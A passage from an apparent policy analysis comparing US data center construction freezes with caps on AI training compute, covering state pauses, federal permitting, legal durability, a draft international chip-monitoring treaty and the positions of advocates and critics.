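Utilities are also setting stricter terms. In Virginia, data centers that sign contracts from January 2027 must commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America's Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) values 67.4 gigawatts of planned sites at more than $2 trillion, or about $30 million per megawatt, so the collateral is at most about 5 percent of a site's cost.

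Rystad Energy expects terms like Virginia's to have a more lasting effect than the pauses, mostly by discouraging speculative projects. The leading AI companies can afford these terms. If a state adopted them in place of its freeze, households might be better protected from higher bills, but the companies closest to building dangerous AI could expand.

### Federal land and federal permits

A state or local freeze has little force on land the federal government owns. President Trump and his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, want data centers on public land partly to get around local opposition, according to American Journal News. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal reviews for projects that cost more than $500 million or add more than 100 MW of demand, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*.

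Democrats have responded with bills to keep data centers off public land. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced one on November 11. Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan plans to revive one that House Republicans blocked. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will lead the Senate's energy committee next year, is working on a third. S. 4214 would also close this loophole because it would cover AI data centers nationwide. Trump could veto any of these bills.

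The permitting bill that 73 senators voted to advance in November could weaken state freezes further. The Nation reports that it would limit states' power to set stricter standards than the federal government under the Clean Water Act. It would also make it easier for developers to sue when the government denies a permit on environmental grounds. New York's freeze works by withholding state environmental permits, so developers might be able to use the bill against it if it becomes law, depending on the final wording. The bill still needs another Senate vote and House approval.

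### What keeps a freeze in place

Officials often find it easier to extend a freeze than to end it. The Baltimore County Council in Maryland voted to extend its moratorium through 2027, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. A council member who votes to let construction resume risks being voted out at the next election, as happened to several Ohio officials who approved projects. Companies that already own data centers may also defend a freeze that protects them from competitors.

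S. 4214 would have a further protection once enacted, because 41 senators could block a repeal with a filibuster, just as they can now block the bill.

### California's nuclear freeze

California has kept a similar freeze on new nuclear power plants for about half a century. State lawmakers adopted it in June 1976, days before a vote on a stricter ballot measure. It bars new plants until the federal government approves a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste, and a state commission decides whether that has happened. Voters rejected the ballot measure by about two to one, but the freeze was still in force in 2025.

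The federal government hasn't come close to meeting the condition. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent burial site in 1987 but stopped funding the project in 2011. Roughly 100,000 tons of spent fuel now sit at current and former plants, and the total grows by more than 2,000 tons a year, according to KSAT's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage* (2025).

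California's ban on new nuclear plants exempted four reactors already under construction. Two of them, at Diablo Canyon, were due to close by 2025, but in 2022 lawmakers voted to let them run until as late as 2030 because the state feared power shortages. A state can therefore forbid new plants for decades while becoming more reluctant to close old ones. Owners of existing data centers could expect similar treatment.

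The Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear reactors in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, so the same ban might have failed if California had argued that reactors were dangerous. If Congress ever gave the federal government sole authority over AI safety, a state that had frozen data center construction to keep power bills down would probably have a stronger legal case for keeping its freeze than one that had done it to prevent superintelligence.

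This kind of law is less durable than California's experience suggests. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions on new reactors in 2016, and Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed or loosened theirs between 2017 and 2022, all without waiting for a permanent waste site. California's lawmakers also faced little pressure to change the law for much of this time, because nuclear plants were expensive and few companies wanted to build them. By contrast, American data centers started in 2026 alone will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026).

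### Pledges in Texas, Georgia and Ohio

Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor of Texas on January 19, 2027, has promised to pause data center approvals until the legislature protects residents. Her pause could last eight months or two years, because the legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. Its next session ends on May 31. Republicans hold the state Senate by 19 to 12, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, so she will need some of their votes. If the two sides can't agree by June, they will have to wait for the 2029 regular session unless she calls a special one.

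Hinojosa will have to stop environmental permits again, because the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, has let them resume. Before he did, just after the election, the investment adviser Gordon Johnson said that she would only have to keep the existing moratorium in place, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. She can name the chairs of the relevant agencies, which should help her stop the permits. Developers have a good reason to apply early for stormwater permits so that they can clear land before she takes office.

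Texas's decision to resume issuing data center air permits may also make a quick compromise less likely. The investment bank TD Cowen expects Hinojosa's allies to demand a firm stand in response, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has said she will sign an executive order pausing construction. It is unclear whether the order would survive a court challenge, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026). Local governments control zoning there, so she may have to rely on state permits. Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the commission that sets the terms the main electric utility offers data centers. If a court struck down the pause, the commission could still make projects more expensive.

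Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a moratorium on data centers until they meet conditions such as hiring union workers and paying all their utility costs. She hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order, and Republicans still control both chambers of the legislature. But her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, also promised to halt approvals until his own data center law passed, so some Republican legislators may accept a short pause.

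### How much capacity the pauses would delay

Some widely quoted estimates about these pledges measure different things, so they are easy to misread as showing that the pledges will end the data center boom. Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a commentary hostile to both of Sanders's bills, attributes one of these estimates to Goldman Sachs, as does CoinGape.

| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Result |
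|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, according to Live Trading News | Planned capacity in states that Democrats who back wider or longer moratoriums will control | 45% |
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause | 158.6 GW, or 41% |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity announced for 2027–2030 in states that will have Democratic governors | 77% of 300 GW |
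| Gordon Johnson, in CBS News | Capacity that Hinojosa's election could stall in Texas | 13 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity delayed by a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 | About 3 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity delayed if the pauses last another year | More than 10 GW |

The percentages cover every project developers have announced in states where a pause might happen, including many that would never open even without a pause. Rystad Energy expects only 121 of the 300 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2030, and only 16 percent of that capacity still needs approval. Delaying 3 gigawatts would affect about 2.5 percent of the expected total. If Texas agencies took six to eight months to restart approvals after the pause, rather than two, about 7 gigawatts would be delayed.

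Even 3 gigawatts could power about 1.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the delay could matter a lot to a company waiting for that capacity. But Rystad Energy expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030.

Goldman expects the halts to be short-lived, according to Live Trading News, and one of its strategists suggested that some companies might spend more in 2027 to start projects before new rules take effect. The bank's forecasts fit that view. In October it lowered its estimate of American data center capacity at the end of 2027 by only 5 gigawatts, to 90 (CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*, 2026). Three weeks after the election, it said another 52 gigawatts could open in 2028, but warned that policy changes might slow growth (CNA's *Goldman says US data center boom through 2028 will lift power*).

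### What wears down a cap

A training-compute cap would put few construction workers out of work and leave existing chatbots running. Its main opponents would be the handful of companies that want to train larger models, and they have plenty of money for politics. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all donated to leading Republican campaign groups before the midterms, according to American Journal News. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

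Officials could weaken a training-compute cap without repealing it. Raising the limit from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would let AI companies do training runs ten times as large, and most voters would never notice. Lifting a construction freeze would be more visible, because people living near a site would see the trucks return.

The companies might not even need to change the limit, because better training methods weaken a fixed limit over time. At the low estimate given earlier, models trained within the limit after four years could be as capable as models that take about 80 times as much computation today, so the cap would no longer be much of a pause even if it were still law.

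Fear of foreign rivals could end a cap more suddenly. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal pause in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, and none of the three has tested there since. A treaty on training runs would be harder to sustain, because other countries could not detect a training run as easily as an atmospheric explosion.

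Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause lasted about two and a half years before the company, also under competitive pressure, dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A law would remove some of the competitive pressure to abandon a pause, since every American developer would have to stop and none could repeal the law alone. But it would not stop Chinese developers, and companies that had broken their own promises because of competition would probably make the same argument to Congress.

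### An agency without money or staff

A cap also needs people to check training records and take violators to court. Opponents can stop this work without changing the law by cutting the agency's budget. Congress cut funding for Yucca Mountain, which is still the country's legally chosen nuclear waste site. A president can also tell an agency to stop working. In February 2025, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered its staff to halt nearly all their work, although Congress had not changed the laws they enforced.

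If opponents severely cut funding for the AI department in the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would legally last longer, but hardly anyone would be left to enforce it. If they made the cuts after the pause ended, nobody could approve new advanced systems, so developers would have a strong reason to ask Congress to restore the money or repeal the approval requirement.

The bill's criminal penalties might discourage violations even under a president who opposed the cap. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an engineer who broke the law in 2030 could still face prosecution under the next president. A sympathetic president could pardon the engineer, but the engineer couldn't count on a pardon before starting the training run.

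### Orders, state laws and acts of Congress

The compute thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order lasted less than 15 months. He signed the order on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make developers' reports routine, but it never finished the rule. A final rule would usually have taken months to withdraw.

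Trump could not revoke the thresholds in European Union and California law, and both remain in force. This shows the advantage of a statute, but it is weaker evidence of how long a cap would last, because those laws mostly require paperwork, testing and safety plans, which a large company can afford. A company that could earn billions from a bigger model would fight much harder against a law that forbade training it.

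| Legal form | Construction freeze | Training-compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's order | Quick to impose, but the governor or a successor can revoke it | Governors have little power over training |
| State law | Outlasts a governor, but has little force on federal land | Developers could train in another state |
| President's order | Could block federal land and federal permits, but not most private construction | The next president could revoke it, and a court might do so sooner |
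| Act of Congress | Remains until Congress repeals it | Remains until Congress repeals it, but officials might raise the limit or fail to enforce it |

Most of the statewide freezes so far are governors' orders, which are the easiest kind to undo. Tom's Hardware notes that the governors of New York and Texas bypassed their legislatures to impose pauses they can revoke themselves. Texas Governor Greg Abbott's environmental freeze ended after about eight weeks. Legislators would have to vote to repeal a law like the one New York's legislature passed, though it would expire after a year anyway.

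A president would have trouble imposing either measure nationwide without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. A president who ordered companies to stop training large models would probably face a similar lawsuit. An act of Congress would be far more secure, but Trump, whose term lasts until January 2029, is very unlikely to sign one.

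A state could try to cap training compute by banning the sale of models trained above a limit, wherever they were trained. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised most of them in other states. Congress could still override a state cap. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to discourage states from regulating AI for years. The House is now working on an AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the latest version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a stricter state cap might survive.

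## Using both measures together

Senator Sanders put the construction freeze and the training-compute cap in separate bills, but Congress could combine them in several ways. The table assumes that a company's computing capacity would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that under a freeze the company could only swap old chips for more efficient ones.

| Design | New data centers | Training above the cap | Growth in capacity over two years |
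|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze first, cap later | Illegal until inspectors can enforce a cap | Legal until then | At most about double |
| Freeze and cap together | Illegal | Illegal | At most about double |
| Cap, with building only at monitored sites | Legal with monitoring equipment | Illegal | Up to sixfold |
| Cap alone | Legal | Illegal | About sixfold |

### Trading a freeze for a cap

Congress could stop construction first and let it resume only once a cap was in force and inspectors could check it. S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill to freeze construction, works roughly this way, but the only safety law it requires before construction resumes would not have to limit training. A bill designed to replace the freeze with a cap would instead require the cap itself, a completed register of large chip clusters and a first round of inspections. Officials could judge fairly easily whether each condition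 had been met.

The freeze would give builders a reason to accept the cap. A cloud company earns money from a new data center whether its customers train giant models or process payroll, so it might support a cap that let construction restart. A laboratory planning a much larger model would gain less from that trade. The freeze would also help inspectors, who could list the country's chips while the total was barely changing.

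A lawsuit can end a pause before officials have written the permanent rules. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes how a developer sued Hill County, the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners unanimously rescinded it and chose a development checklist instead. Congress has much broader powers than a Texas county, but it would also face much richer opponents.

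The main weakness of this design is the gap before the cap begins. Developers who knew a cap was coming would have a strong incentive to train their largest models first, on chips they already owned. The cap might also never take effect. An article in Cardinal News warns that a pause can become "the whole plan", a way to calm voters without deciding what the rules should be.

Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of Brookings argue that moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight and that companies need to be accountable. Their objection applies strongly to S. 4214 as a way to control AI, because the bill would shut a company's construction site without giving officials a clear right to ask what the company trains in its existing buildings. The objection is weaker against a freeze that can end only when a working oversight system exists.

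### Starting both on the same day

If the two measures began together, the cap would prevent a giant training run on existing chips, and the freeze would keep companies from stockpiling chips while the cap was in force. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. By that measure, two years under a cap alone would add about 0.8 orders of magnitude to the overhang, compared with at most 0.3 under both measures.

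The freeze could not remove the overhang that would exist on the first day. A 100-day training run on 200,000 H100s could already use about 70 times the compute limit in the Sanders and Casar bill, so regulators would still have to raise the limit in stages.

The cap would ease the computing shortage caused by the freeze, because companies could use some of their training chips to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that inference accounts for 44 percent of OpenAI's computing. At that share, the company could serve a little more than twice as much demand if it moved the rest to inference. The actual gain would be smaller, because researchers would keep running experiments below the cap.

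Passing both of Sanders's bills would not quite produce this design, because the pause on training could end while the construction freeze continued. A combined law would need one set of conditions for lifting both measures.

A policy that combined both measures would have to overcome the opponents of each at once. Developers could still build better software tools around existing models, which takes little computation.

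### Gathering the world's chips

The most developed combined plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which pairs a training cap of 10^24 FLOP with control over nearly all AI chips. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a facility that inspectors could visit. Companies could keep very large data centers where they are if they added monitoring and security equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into shared facilities, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

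Governments would update a register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't hide a working chip by declaring it faulty. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a site was doing forbidden training, the owner would have to switch off the chips there.

Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest clusters. Governments would bring those above 100,000 H100-equivalents under control within 10 days and those above 10,000 over the next 30 days. This would give inspectors time to expand their work, but it would also give cheating governments time to hide smaller clusters.

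The draft contains no construction freeze, and a strict freeze could make it harder to carry out. Gathering scattered chips at the monitored sites might require building new halls there, and S. 4214 would forbid that construction. Combining the two measures would therefore require an exemption for it.

### Limits at the chip factory

The draft treaty would control the supply of chips rather than limit the construction of data centers. Inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally buy chips from one another, while countries outside the treaty would normally get none. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a new factory can supply chips for many years.

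The treaty's Executive Council could also limit yearly chip production to what owners needed to replace aging chips and expand modestly. This would affect companies that build abroad and owners who put faster chips in old buildings, whom a national construction freeze can miss. But the limit would have to be set in total computing speed rather than number of chips. If owners replaced a fifth of the world's chips in a year, one for one, with chips twice as fast, total capacity would still rise by 20 percent.

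Production limits are meant to lengthen the time a country would need to build superintelligence after leaving the treaty. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept pursuing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Dismantling existing chips and factories would be safer, because rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but it would end the AI services the treaty is supposed to preserve.

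The same researchers sketch a path to the treaty. The United States and China would first track chips and share information, then notify each other of major training runs. The two countries would test ways to check chip use while negotiating the limits. Much of the verification work would therefore come before any restriction, which reverses the order of a freeze-first plan. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist.

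### Building only under monitoring

A single country could adopt part of this plan by letting companies open new data centers only if they registered the chips and installed monitoring equipment. Companies would have a good reason to pay for the equipment, and users would still get more computing capacity. If total capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, monitored sites would hold 60 percent of it after one year and 84 percent after two.

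Those percentages make the design look safer than it is. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. About 800 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, so one percent of today's roughly 20 million frontier chips could complete about 250 such training runs a year. The rule would also have to cover old sites. Scher and colleagues hope that, once secure monitoring technology exists, engineers could add it to already registered chips within one or two years.

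For now, inspectors would have to rely heavily on site visits and company records, because network monitors for this purpose aren't ready. A legislature eager to restart construction might accept monitoring equipment that nobody regularly checked. Companies could then build at full speed while the public believed that inspectors were checking it.

### A cap while construction continues

A cap alone would face less opposition than any design that includes a freeze. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a similar measure, in which an international agency would have to approve large training runs. Under its proposal, developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety.

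PauseAI would apply that rule to any model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. The abilities test could cover small, efficient models that a FLOP limit misses. It would also forbid a large number of models, because by 2026 many fairly small ones outperformed GPT-4.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to the computing resources needed for dangerous training. The plan goes further than a cap alone because it would also limit chip production. One co-author, Joep Meindertsma, is from PauseAI.

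Without such limits, the overhang would grow every year and the inspectors' job would get harder. If Colossus 2's computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 0.03 percent of its chip time over 90 days after two years, down from about 0.2 percent. A company that decided to break the law could also complete a forbidden run faster.

### Who wants which measure

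Sanders now pushes hardest for the pause on training. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in an early December speech and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He cited November's votes against data centers as evidence that the public wants action.

AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that only a federal pause can stop developers from moving to places with weaker protections. After opposition in Memphis, for instance, one project moved across the state line. The institute wants the pause to last until public protections are in place.

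Some critics on the left want more public control of AI but doubt that a freeze would provide it. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut". The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer", saying it relies on arbitrary ceilings and could derail innovation. People who object to arbitrary limits on buildings would probably object to a FLOP limit too.

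In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies asked for something milder than either measure. They called on the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories "don't want a pause". Their request fits the early steps of the treaty plan, which would develop verification before anyone agreed to a limit.

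In *Press Play To Continue*, the AI policy writer Leicht argues that even people whose main concern is catastrophe should oppose any pause. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build a market for independent audits, and use what the auditors learned to design narrow laws. He also lists the near absence of a compute overhang as a good feature of current AI progress. That is a reason to dislike a cap that lets construction continue, but not a cap combined with a freeze.

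In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge calls the freeze a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit computation, which in turn is meant to slow AI. She expects developers to build elsewhere, as they did in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia during Singapore's freeze. She would rather have Congress fund a stronger AI safety institute that could require tests of leading models.

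### Does a freeze help win a cap?

A reader's comment under Purser's article argues that the freeze can build a coalition. People who come to a campaign worried about pollution or jobs hear about other dangers from AI, and they may listen because the campaign takes their concerns seriously. PauseAI says policymakers have no constituency that cares about AI as a threat to human existence. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

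The construction freeze has attracted supporters quickly. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the group's first call for a national moratorium without considering it, months before other groups and Sanders took it up.

Leicht argues that such a coalition would pass the wrong law. Advocates worried about catastrophe would be among its weakest members, so in negotiations they would lose the provisions they care about most, such as limits on AI that companies use internally. Politicians would also want a domestic victory before the next presidential primaries and leave the treaty for later. He thinks a freeze without a treaty would push chips, money and researchers abroad, which could be worse than no freeze. The same objection applies to a domestic cap without a treaty.

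Hawley's focus on electricity rates and the Democrats' narrower bills on public land both support part of this argument. The coalition therefore seems better at stopping construction than at limiting training.

Leicht also predicts that moderates will attack the freeze to show that they aren't against technology. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, both Democrats, did so within hours of its introduction. But by September possible presidential candidates were rushing to release their own AI plans, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had proposed regulation. The summer's AI incidents may explain this better than the freeze does, but the freeze doesn't seem to have made AI regulation too risky for politicians to support.

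Sanders's name has not obviously made a pause a partisan issue among voters, since most Republicans supported his September plan in the Data for Progress poll. There is equally little evidence that the freeze wins votes for a cap. If the sponsors reintroduce both bills in 2027, the number of lawmakers who sign the freeze and then the cap will be a better test of that than any poll so far.
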